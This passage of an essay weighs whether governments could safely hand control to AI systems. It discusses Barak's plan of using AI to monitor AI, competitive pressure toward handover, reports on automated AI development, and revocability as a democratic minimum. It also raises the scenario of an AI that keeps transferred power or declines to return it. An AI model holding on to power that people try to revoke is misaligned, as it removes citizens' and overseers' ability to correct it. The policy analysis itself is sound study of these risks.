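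The distinction is therefore worth keeping, but somebody has to apply it to whole areas of policy as well as to single systems. Parliament could ask every few years who decided how many people get disability benefit, and whether that person or body could have decided otherwise. If the number resulted from the outputs of several models, parliament has delegated a choice of aims, even if the separate statutes call it something else.

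### Whether there is a stable alternative

Mowshowitz thinks critics of handover have a problem because every alternative he knows of, apart from not building superintelligent AI, seems either worse or too unstable to last. He also thinks most AI companies and their leaders have nothing better to propose, even though they know people don't want a handover.

He discusses an alternative from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. According to Mowshowitz, the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon suggests why caps are hard to keep. He writes that organisations have prospered for decades by betting on machines, so they end up giving more of themselves to AI whatever they intend. The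 remark is informal, but it describes the competitive pressure that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

This pressure affects some delegations more than others. A benefits agency that keeps its caseworkers won't lose its claimants to a foreign rival, so Mowshowitz's claim is much more convincing about companies and armies. But the same pressure threatens the option he exempts, an agreement not to build superintelligence, because the parties would be tempted to break it. The agreement's real advantage is that people could change their minds a decade later, which they could not do after handing over control.

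A smaller proposal might help under either plan. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to get reports on how much AI companies have automated their own development work. Governments would then know how far a handover had gone while they could still step in, though the reports wouldn't prevent one.

### Whether anything could offset an irrevocable transfer

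The usual measures that compensate for delegating a power depend on people being able to take it back. An appeal is useful because a tribunal can overrule the system, and an audit is useful because somebody can act on it. After an irrevocable transfer, tribunals and citizens' panels would keep their influence only as long as the AI allowed it. They might work very well for decades, but citizens would have no way to restore them if they stopped working.

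Small risks also become large when the delegation is permanent. If the system has a 1 percent chance each year of beginning to govern badly, the chance that this happens at least once in fifty years is about 40 percent. Citizens who couldn't revoke the delegation would have to live with the result, as would their grandchildren, when they might otherwise have replaced the system after a few bad years.

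A defender of handover could answer that a fully aligned AI would carry a far smaller risk, or that it would give power back if people asked. If it reliably did so, the transfer would be revocable and this objection would no longer apply. But people would be relying on a promise, and the only full test would be to ask for the power back. Governments can run that test on smaller delegations. The benefits agency could return one region to human decisions for a month every year and find out what had stopped working before a full return was needed.

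No democratic safeguard could make up for a truly irrevocable transfer of power. Someone who judges governments only by results could still accept such a transfer, but anyone who wants to balance democratic goods against one another should treat revocability as a minimum requirement.

A government willing to pay enough can undo most delegations, so revocability is in practice a matter of degree. A minimum standard must therefore specify how revocable a delegation has to be. One reasonable standard is that parliament must be able to take back any delegated power within a single term, at a cost it has estimated and published in advance. Voters who elect a party to end a delegation could then see it end before the next election.

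### What refusing would cost

Refusing to delegate can also do permanent harm. Mills reports an argument that keeping control would be irrational, and perhaps unethical, once AI had proved better than people at curing diseases and preventing disasters. Its proponents argue that if self-driving cars would prevent 5,000 deaths a year and parliament delays them for ten years, there will be 50,000 preventable deaths. Critics of delegation who treat delay as the cautious choice tend not to count these deaths.

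Most of these benefits, however, don't require anyone to give up the power to revoke AI's authority. A country can license automated cars and withdraw the licence if they start to kill people. Nobody has to accept Altman's imagined bargain of a cure for cancer in return for all future control, because hospitals can use a drug that AI designed without AI running the country. Preventable deaths are a strong reason to automate particular tasks quickly, but they are a reason for a permanent handover only if keeping the power to revoke would itself cause deaths.

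War is the most likely case. Mills reports that Amodei has said fully autonomous weapons may eventually be needed to defend democracy if its adversaries deploy them first. A defence system that waited for a general's approval might lose to one that didn't. Even here, a government could let the system act alone for an hour and keep the power to stop it afterwards, though it couldn't undo what the system had done.

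Competition between states is the best argument for accepting a delegation that would be difficult to reverse. If a rival gave AI control of its economy and army and became much stronger as a result, a country that had refused to do the same might lose its self-government to the rival instead of to AI. The argument holds only if the gains are that large and come from handing over control, not from ordinary automation that a cautious country could copy. The same risk gives both countries a reason to agree on limits before either feels forced to act. A country that couldn't get such an agreement might reasonably delegate much of its defence, but it wouldn't need to let AI decide how much to pay people who can't work.
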